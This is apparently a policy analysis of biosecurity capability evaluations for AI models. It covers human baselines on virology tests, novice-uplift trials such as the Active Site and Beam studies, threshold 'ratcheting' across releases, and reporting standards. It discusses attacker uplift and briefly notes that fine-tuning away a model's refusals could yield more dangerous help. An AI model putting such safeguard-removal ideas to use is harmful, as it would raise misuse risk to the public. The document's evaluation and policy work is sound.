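The mismatch could favour either the model or the experts. The experts averaged 22.1% overall. If they scored 30% on the text questions, they would have scored about 18.5% on those with images. If they scored 12% on the text questions, they would have scored about 27% on the others. A text-only model that scored 22% would seem level with the experts in both cases, but on the text questions it would be 8 points behind them in the first and 10 points ahead in the second.

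LAB-Bench helps only a little in deciding which case is more likely. Its figure-reading questions show that a model can be far behind people at interpreting images, but they don't show whether virologists find VCT's text questions easier or harder than the rest of VCT.

Leaving out questions with images can also make a text-only model look better than one that took the whole test. A hypothetical model that scores 60% on the text questions and 40% on those with images would average about 46%. A text-only model with the same 60% would appear 14 points ahead, although both scored the same on the text questions.

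The best solution is to recalculate the expert average for the same 101 questions, which requires only the existing question-by-question results. The smaller set makes the comparison less precise: for a model that scores around 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is about ±10 points on 101 questions, compared with about ±5.5 on the full test.

That margin matters if the developer wants to make a claim about virology problems in general. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and recommends calculating them differently. A text-only model may beat the experts on these 101 questions without being better at virology problems described in words. Its score is even weaker evidence about virology problems of every kind, because more than two-thirds of VCT's questions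 include an image and an attacker's failed experiments would often need visual inspection too.

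## Whether beating a human baseline shows meaningful uplift

Even a fair comparison, with the same questions in the same format, shows only that a model answers a set of questions better than a group of people did. Concluding that the model would give novices meaningful uplift takes five premises:

1. The model matches or beats experts on the test.
2. The test covers what novices lack.
3. A novice can draw the model's knowledge out.
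4. Lack of knowledge is what holds novices back.
5. Existing tools do not already supply that knowledge.

If all five hold, people with access to the model should be able to do much more than they could before. If any fails, that conclusion no longer follows, although it could still be true for another reason.

The first premise now holds for some models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Beam scored 61% on HPCT, while experts scored 31%. On the text-only questions in a revised version of VCT, Beam scored 52% and experts scored 21.1%. Experts with more time or better-matched questions might narrow these gaps of about 30 points, but they probably would not close them.

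### Whether the test covers what novices lack

Specialists write the questions in specialist language, but Hong and colleagues point out that people often treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices. A troubleshooting question describes an experiment that someone has already set up and a result they have recognised as wrong, and a novice may never get that far. Someone starting from nothing has to work out which materials to order and how to use unfamiliar equipment, and the tests cover little of either.

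However, a test can be a good proxy without covering everything. A model that can diagnose a failed virology experiment can probably also explain what a common reagent is for, which is easier and much more widely written about. The tests are therefore a reasonably good proxy for the knowledge that novices lack, but they do not measure manual skill, which matters for the fourth premise.

### Whether novices can draw the knowledge out

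In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using AI models often scored lower than the models did alone, even though they could have copied the questions straight into a model. Part of the reason may be that they trusted the models too little, since 83% tried to verify the models' answers and greater deference was associated with better scores.

A determined user could avoid much of this loss on a written test by accepting the model's answer. That would be harder in a real project, where nobody supplies a well-phrased question. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In their laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, even though judging cell health is partly visual. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI models that covered their image tools.

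Hong and colleagues also found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

Novices should be able to draw out a larger share of a model's knowledge as people become more practised at using models and models get better at working out what a confused user needs.

### The Active Site trial

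The fourth premise would fail if novices were held back mainly by something other than knowledge, such as clumsy technique or too little practice. The largest relevant trial took place at Active Site, a research nonprofit, between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone (76 people) or with the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (77 people). The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

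Participants spent up to 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the "core" tasks, which together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

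The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (*P* = 0.759).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
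| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

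They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since a person who reaches the fourth step of a task has usually passed the first three, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results.

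The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA task, which explains some of the disappointing results. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

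### What forecasters expected and what the trial could detect

The result surprised many experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the outcome before it was known. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. In their own plans, they had assumed higher rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

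How badly the forecast failed depends on whether one measures uplift as a difference or a ratio. Forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a 15-point gain is very unlikely. Forecasters also expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which the trial did not rule out, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

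Because so few people finished, the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

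Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8% and the comparison would have favoured AI.

### Two readings of the result

On one reading, the tests overstate how much AI helps in practice. Active Site compares the tests to a driver's manual, which a person can memorise without being able to drive. The researchers had picked these models partly for their high scores on tests such as VCT and ProtocolQA, yet most people who used the models could not complete the core tasks. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) likewise conclude that AI provides uplift, but mainly on digital tasks, and that physical skill remains a substantial barrier.

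On the other reading, the trial was too small and too short to find a moderate benefit, and its models are now old. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a smaller pilot, cautions that one such study is not a lasting baseline for AI systems in general, because they change so quickly. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated the barrier of tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing. The cell-growing results give this some support, since 55% of novices succeeded without AI at a task experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

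These readings are compatible. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable many novices to do the whole sequence of tasks within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about smaller effects, and provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

It also can't show which premise failed. Novices with AI may have known what to do but lacked the manual skill, in which case the fourth premise is false, or they may never have got the right advice from the models, in which case the third is. A future trial could separate the two by adding a third group that can send written questions to a human expert. If that group also failed, better advice would not be enough. If it succeeded, its success rate would be a useful human baseline, because it would show how much an expert adviser helps a novice at the bench.

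### Which existing tools to count

The fifth premise depends on what counts as an existing tool. Hong and colleagues gave their control group no AI, but anyone can now download a capable open-weight model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many of the capability thresholds developers use do not specify whether the comparison group already has AI help.

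Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 22% with the best existing open-weight model, and 25% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over the internet alone and 3 points over the open-weight model, which people can already download.

There is a good argument for using the smaller figure when deciding whether to release the new model. Withholding it would leave the older one available, so an attacker would lose only the extra 3 points. OpenAI considered differential harm for this reason when it assessed gpt-oss.

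This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. For example, the older model might be the fourth in a series in which each model scored only 3 points higher than the one before.

| Tools available (hypothetical) | Novices who succeed | Gain over the previous row | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | – | – |
| First open-weight model | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
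| Second | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |

A rule that allowed any release adding less than 5 points would approve all five models. Each developer could correctly say that its own model made little difference, but together the five would make novices two and a half times as likely to succeed.

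A fixed reference point, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's framework, prevents this drift. But once existing models have passed the threshold, every new model of similar ability passes it too, and the comparison no longer shows what one more release would change. Developers should therefore report both the gain over existing models, which is relevant to a single release, and the gain over a fixed date, which shows how much all the releases together have changed the risk.

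The smaller figure is also much harder to measure. With a one-sided test at the usual 5% level and 80% power, a trial would need about 76 people per group to detect the difference between 10% and 25%, but about 2,500 to detect the difference between 22% and 25%. A developer that compares its model with a similar one in a small trial will nearly always find no significant difference, even if one exists.

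Even a control group with no access to AI changes over time. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 16 practitioners, whose concerns included shifts in users' abilities before a trial begins. Someone who has spent three years asking chatbots about biology is not comparable to a novice from 2021, even if they can't use AI during the trial.

### The Beam trial

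Reflection AI chose the narrower comparison for Beam. It recruited 20 people without scientific or technical degrees. Ten were given a pre-release version of Beam, and the other ten were given Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Each person had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the assigned model. A specialist marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

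The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, so both medians were zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average falls to about 1.1, so the trial gives almost no basis for ranking the two models.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The results do not support so strong a conclusion. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over ordinary search. One of the ten people scored above zero on Beam, so the true share among similar people could be as high as about 45%.

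The low scores suggest that most people with little education in science would make little or no progress in five hours with either model. But a task on which 17 of 20 people score zero is a poor way to compare models, for the same reason that a very hard written test is. The score of 56 matters most for misuse, and the averages and medians obscure it. The person who got that score may have known more at the start or been unusually good at questioning the model. A larger trial would show how often people score this high.

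Refusals may explain part of Beam's low score. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Someone who downloaded Beam and trained away its refusals might get more help from it than the participants did.

Reflection AI used the trial, along with test scores and other evidence, to judge Beam's added biological risk "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". This may well be right, but a later developer can make the same argument with Beam as part of its baseline, and the drift in the table above would continue. Adding an internet-only group of ten people would have cost little and provided a fixed reference point, though ten people are far too few to measure uplift precisely.

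### When a model scores below experts

It can also be wrong to infer that a model is safe because it scores below experts. Suppose novices with the internet score 5%, a model 15% and experts 22%. The model would fall below a threshold set at the expert average, yet a novice who copied its answers would get three times as many right as novices with only the internet. Similarly, on MBCT, novices with AI scored below the experts but above the novices without it.

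A model can also help in ways that the tests don't measure. In the Active Site trial, people with AI were more likely to start the tasks. Even a weak model may be able to tell a beginner what to read first, which could matter more than answering a difficult virology question.

The main objection is that a weak model can also harm a novice's project. A novice who can't spot a wrong answer may waste weeks on it, as the bad advice about DNA sequences suggests. Uplift from a below-expert model could therefore be positive, zero or negative. A score near chance is more reassuring, since the model has little relevant knowledge to draw out. If the score falls between chance and the expert score, a developer needs evidence from people using the model to rule out meaningful uplift.

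### People with some training

Most of this evidence is about novices, but help to people with some training may matter more. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university-level training in biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the field itself would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

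Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. People like these may need help with only one or two steps, so a model could be useful to them well before it could guide a novice through a whole project. A developer that waits for evidence of uplift among novices would then recognize the risk late.

The case for concentrating on novices is that they far outnumber trained people. But the risk a model adds through each group also depends on how much it improves that group's chances. In a hypothetical population, 1,000 untrained would-be attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten trained ones each have a 5% chance, so the expected number of successes is 1 among the untrained and 0.5 among the trained. If a model multiplies the untrained attackers' chance by 1.5 and the trained attackers' chance by 3,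 it adds 0.5 expected successes among the untrained and 1 among the trained. If it triples both groups' chances, it adds 2 and 1 respectively.

So the argument depends on whether training increases the benefit from AI, and there is little evidence on this. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 among 50 biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 points among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' success in growing cells. Nearly all their participants were beginners, though, so the trial could not show how AI affects someone with three years of laboratory experience.

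Trained people are harder to study because they differ so much. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having each person do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order. Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students. Until someone runs such trials, developers can at least collect separate internet-only baselines from biology graduates and complete novices. They can also avoid treating a small effect among novices as proof that a model adds little for everyone else.

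## Using other models as the comparison, and what reports should disclose

Testing people takes time and money, so some developers compare a new model only with other models. This can be reasonable, but the result depends heavily on which models they choose.

### When developers leave out people

McCaslin and colleagues accept two kinds of reason for omitting a human baseline. A baseline may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, for example if the test would require people to make a banned substance. It may also be uninformative, because people find the task trivially easy or weaker models already score far above experts.

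Legal restrictions can make a human baseline harder to collect. In one hypothetical case, a developer whose test covers knowledge subject to US export controls would have to exclude most foreign experts, wait 6 to 12 months for approvals and pay for extra security.

Cost is a weaker excuse for leaving out a human baseline when the test is written. In another of their invented examples, 15 experts work up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, which comes to at most $24,000 before bonuses. A leading company can easily afford that, though a university group releasing a small model might not. If a test's creators have already published expert scores, a developer can reuse them for free, provided its model takes the same version of the test.

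### When every new model beats every expert

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four written tests. The model scored 52.0% on VCT, 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on World Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have. SecureBio placed it in the 100th percentile of experts on all four. The only expert who outscored it on any test had answered just two World Class Biology questions.

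Earlier OpenAI models had already reached the 100th percentile on every test except VCT, so the expert baseline on the other three tests could no longer show whether a new model was more capable than the last. On World Class Biology, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it did not refuse, 10 points above GPT-5.5's score, but both scored above the experts.

SecureBio therefore also ranked GPT-5.5 against other leading models, but refusals complicated the ranking. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HPCT, but it refused more than 90% of the questions and was scored only on the rest. Those may have been unusually easy, so a fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered.

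An expert baseline that is useless for GPT-5.5 may still be informative for a much weaker model. McCaslin and colleagues allow an exemption when less capable models have already outscored the experts, so the developer of a small model can't claim it by citing GPT-5.5's scores.

### Comparing with a stronger model

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, lets developers of less advanced models use a higher-scoring leading model as the comparison, on the reasoning that if the stronger model is safe enough to release, the weaker one should be too. The comparison costs little, and both models can answer the same questions in the same format with the same tools.

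However, the stronger model may be acceptable only because its developer filters its answers and watches for misuse. An open-weight model that scored 10 points lower would have no such protection.

An average can also hide areas where the weaker model is ahead. A small model trained heavily on biology papers might trail by 20 points overall but score higher on questions about troubleshooting experiments, so developers should compare scores on each part of a test as well as the total.

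The weaker model may also improve after release, as people find better ways to prompt it or train it further. STREAM asks developers to predict how much a model's performance could improve over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the weights. A model that is 5 points behind on release day could catch up in that time.

### Comparing with models people already have

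Releasing a model may add little risk if an equally capable one is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft's framework mentions available open-weight models. OpenAI's allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's and the company judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

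To apply such a policy, a company needs to know how capable and how well protected the other model is. This is difficult when a rival company controls access to the model and publishes only some of its results, but easier with open-weight models, because anyone can run the same tests on them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with other models and concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time.

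Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The same conditions apply to a new open-weight release, and ease of switching matters especially for small models. Beam needs hardware that few individuals own, so a small model with the same score would help people who could not run Beam, even though it was already "available".

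### How small steps can cross a danger level

The previous section described how small gains in novices' success rates can add up across releases. The same thing can happen with test scores. CAISI uses a scale on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose that each new open-weight model is 40 points better than the last on a scale like this. Each release then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

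10^(40/400) = 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26.

In this hypothetical series, the first model scores 10%, and the true danger level is 45%. Developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than 6 points above the best model already available.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0% | – |
| Second | 12.3% | 2.3 points |
| Fifth | 21.8% | 3.7 points |
| Eighth | 35.8% | 5.1 points |
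| Ninth | 41.2% | 5.4 points |
| Tenth | 46.9% | 5.7 points |

The danger level goes unnoticed in four steps:

1. The second developer compares its model with the first, finds a gain of 2.3 points and releases it.
2. The second model is now available to everyone, so the third developer uses it as the comparison.
3. Each later release raises the comparison score in the same way, and nobody checks the scores against the danger level.
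4. The tenth model crosses 45%, but its gain is almost the same as the ninth's, so it passes like all the others.

A single jump from 10% to 46.9% would have broken the rule immediately, although it would have led to the same level of danger.

Statistical noise makes the problem worse. If a model's lead over its predecessor varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 50 points, a 200-question test has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. Every gain in the table is smaller than that, so each developer could truthfully report no significant difference from existing models.

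A human baseline would provide a fixed reference point, but developers might drop it too early. If experts score 22% on this test, the sixth model would be the first to beat them, with 26.0%. Developers of later models could then omit the expert baseline as uninformative, four releases before the models became dangerous.

McCaslin and colleagues call this process "ratcheting", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls it "risk creep" but also says that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

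Being available doesn't by itself make a model a suitable baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against comparing a new frontier model with every existing one, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own earlier models. If it does, the whole series in the table could come from one company.

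### Thresholds set by experts

A panel of experts can set a danger level directly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using a Delphi process, in which experts typically give their judgments separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In an invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% on a test is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning.

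A threshold like this doesn't rise when someone releases a better model, and the panel can set it above the best human score. That makes it useful for tests on which models already outscore experts.

The main weakness is that the panel has to guess how a test score translates into real harm. In the Active Site trial, AI helped novices much less than experts expected, and a panel with the same bias might set its threshold too low. But a developer that picks its own panel could choose people who are likely to set a high threshold.

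Panels sometimes describe a dangerous ability without giving it a score. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identifies an emerging consensus on one core threshold, based on discussions among the Forum's member companies and biosafety specialists. An evaluator still has to decide which test results would show that a model had reached such a threshold.

A developer should publish the panel's qualifications and how much its members disagreed, and should set the threshold before testing the model. If the model scores above the panel's threshold, the developer should not dismiss the concern just because the model scored only slightly higher than its predecessor.

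### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues developed the first version of STREAM with feedback from 23 outside experts. It has 28 criteria, ranging from test design to the conclusions a developer draws from the test. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for giving all the minimum information and a full point for also giving all or most of the further details. The table summarises the criteria on baselines.

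| Subject | Minimum | Further details for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including experts' specific fields | How the developer recruited them and any likely bias |
| Human scores | A suitable statistic, such as the average | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that statistic, and differences from the model's test |
| Test conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and the time people typically spent |
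| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief explanation | Supporting evidence, such as an estimated cost |
| Alternative comparison | Another way to interpret the score | Why the comparison is valid and its main uncertainties |

This information must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation tested the people. xAI's expert scores for WMDP and OpenAI's consensus baseline on the tacit knowledge test would fail the first criterion, because neither company says how many experts took part.

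The rule about differences between the human and model tests covers cases where people answered only some of the questions, as with OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. Readers need this information to judge whether the model's score on the full test is comparable to the human score.

STREAM also asks developers to state in advance, where possible, which scores would change their conclusions. In one invented example, a novice baseline of 60% serves as a cutoff on an easy multiple-choice test. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a score above it only means the model needs more testing.

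Developers can keep sensitive details out of a public report if they show them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from it.

STREAM grades only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could use a weak baseline, such as three undergraduates, and still get full marks for disclosure by describing it honestly. Readers would at least know to give the baseline little weight.

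### The audit of three model reports

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published that spring. These were among the most detailed reports available, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was.

Two researchers independently graded most of the tests and recorded their reasons, but only one initially assessed Gemini's report. The full team of three then discussed disagreements, voted on the few that remained and invited the companies to comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might reasonably grade some items differently.

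At least one report fully met each of eight of the 23 criteria, at least one partly met each of another eight, and none met the other seven. A developer that copied the best practice from each report would therefore do much better than any of the three did. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic's document at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and Google's met 5 of 19.

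None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. A reader who learns that a model beat experts therefore cannot tell whether a higher score would have changed those conclusions.

Google's report left out human scores, so Reed and colleagues redrew its chart with expert scores from RAND and the creators of VCT and LAB-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked only somewhat better than earlier Gemini models in the original chart, but in the redrawn one it looked at least roughly level with experts on every test. Those expert scores were all public before Google released its report, so Google could have included them with little work.

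Google's report was better than the others in one respect, as it gave labelled confidence intervals for its VCT score.

### Reporting since the audit

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined. That paper focuses on reports on outside audits, so developers may be disclosing more about their own tests while still disclosing little about tests run by others.

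*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger review of AI tests in general, covering about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models on 635 tests. Of the model and test combinations examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a model setting.

For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. So if a developer takes a rival's score from the rival's own report, an apparent gap of a few points may come from different prompts or settings. It would be safer to run both models under the same conditions and publish the settings, which is easy when the other model's weights are free to download.

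## Reading the scores of small open-weight models against each baseline

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), a small open-weight model that writes and reasons about computer code, with three larger ones. Meta ran all four on the same tests itself. CWM has 32 billion parameters. At about four bits per parameter, its weights would take up roughly 17 GB, which fits on a high-end home graphics card.

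### CWM against chance, novices and experts

The table compares CWM's scores with chance and published human scores. It also includes the 2024 score of the much smaller Zephyr-7B, and a hypothetical model that scores 65% on WMDP biology and 15% on VCT. CWM reads only text, so Meta gave it only the 101 VCT questions that have no images. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model and test | Format | Model | Chance | Internet-only novices | Experts | Verdict |
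|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | Single-choice | 65.5% | 25% | – | 61% | Above experts |
| CWM, WMDP biology | Single-choice | 78.1% | 25% | – | 61% | Above experts |
| CWM, WMDP chemistry | Single-choice | 64.6% | 25% | – | 43% | Above experts |
| CWM, VCT | Multiple-response | 23.8% | 6% or less | 5.1% | 22.2% | Flips: above novices, level with experts |
| CWM, HPCT | Multiple-response | 31.2% | 6% or less | 10.4% | 31% | Flips: above novices, level with experts |
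| CWM, MBCT | Multiple-response | 32.7% | 6% or less | – | 33% | Level with experts |
| CWM, BioLP-Bench | Open-ended | 17.7% | About 0% | – | 38% | Flips: below experts |
| Hypothetical, WMDP biology | Single-choice | 65% | 25% | – | 61% | Above experts |
| Hypothetical, VCT | Multiple-response | 15% | 6% or less | 5.1% | 22.2% | Flips: above novices, below experts |

CWM scores higher than experts on WMDP but less than half as high as they do on BioLP-Bench, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. A developer could therefore make the model look better or much worse than experts by publishing only one of the two results.

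The WMDP comparison is the weakest of these, because the experts who scored 61% probably answered many questions outside their areas. If specialists scored 85% within their areas, as in the earlier hypothetical, CWM would be 7 points below them.

On VCT, HPCT and MBCT, "level with experts" is a rough comparison. Meta gives CWM's VCT score a 95% margin of ±6.2 points, so the model could be anywhere from about 5 points below the virologists' average to 8 above it. Meta lists the expert scores with a margin of ±0.0, as if they were exact, but those scores come from small groups of people, and SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only some of the questions.

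Meta also compared a text-only model with an expert score from the full VCT, which includes images. This mismatch probably matters little, because Reflection AI reports that experts scored 21.1% on the text questions in a revised version of VCT, about the same as on the full original test.

The hypothetical model's split result is realistic. Amazon's Nova models, though not open-weight, show the same pattern. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nova 1.0 Pro and the later Nova 2.0 Lite both scored 82% on WMDP biology, but scored 15% and 29% respectively on VCT. A developer who relied on WMDP would have seen no change between the two models, even though the first scored below the virologists' average on VCT and the second scored above it.

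A model's size does not reliably predict its score either. The largest model in Meta's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as CWM, but scored only 2 points higher on VCT. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about a quarter of Qwen3-Coder's size and scored 15 points higher. Developers therefore need to test a small model directly instead of assuming it is far behind the large ones.

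Meta built further private tests with outside experts but reports only model scores. On one, CWM scored 69.5% on questions with a single correct answer and 28.7% on a separate set of questions with several correct answers. Without human scores, these results show only that CWM scored lower than the three larger models.

### Smaller models on LAB-Bench

Meta found that all four of its models scored below experts on the LAB-Bench tasks it used, with one exception. On questions about the research literature, scores rose sharply when the models could search a collection of papers. The collection contained every paper the questions were based on, so finding the right one was easier than on the open web.

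Access to tools can therefore change how a model compares with a human baseline as much as the choice of people in that baseline can. A small model without a search tool is at a disadvantage against experts who could look things up, and an attacker could easily connect the model to a search engine. A developer should test the model with and without search.

Wizwand's results page *Biological Reasoning on BioAlchemy* lists LAB-Bench scores from April 2026 for several models smaller than CWM, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. BioAlchemist-8B, the third model in the table, appears in two versions, and the scores here are for the one trained on more data.

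| LAB-Bench task | Qwen3-8B | BioAlchemist-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Experts, original format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42.7% | 46.2% | 52.8% | 79% |
| DNA sequences (SeqQA) | 8.4% | 22.3% | 18.1% | – |
| Cloning scenarios | 5.8% | 15.2% | 7.3% | 60% |

All three models seem to be far behind experts, but the models and experts may not have answered questions in the same format. The expert scores come from single-choice questions. Random guessing would earn 10% on a question with ten options, which is more than gpt-oss-20b scored on the cloning scenarios. This may be because the models had to write their own answers, or because the marking software failed to read many of them.

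The format matters most for ProtocolQA. If gpt-oss-20b chose from a list, its 52.8% is 26 points below the experts' score. If it wrote its own answers, it scored 11 points above the median expert's 42% on the open-ended version. Such a lead seems unlikely, because OpenAI found that even its much stronger o3 scored below 42% on that version. An easier format or more generous marking is a better explanation. Neither human score is a safe baseline for the 52.8% until someone establishes which format the models had.

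Extra training can also change a small model's position. BioAlchemist-8B beat gpt-oss-20b on two of the three tasks with less than half as many parameters. Of its two versions, the one trained on three times as much data scored 15.2% on the cloning scenarios, and the other scored 11.5%.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the smaller model, with 21 billion parameters, can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and needs a single 80 GB graphics processor, which is specialist equipment. OpenAI ran its biology tests only on the larger model.

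The larger model's results are probably an upper limit for the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, which scored lower on general knowledge tests, for example 71.5% against 80.1% on GPQA Diamond. This is not certain, because gpt-oss-20b scored slightly higher on one mathematics test with tools, 98.7% against 97.9%. A few biology tests on gpt-oss-20b, the version that an attacker with an ordinary computer could use, would have settled the question.

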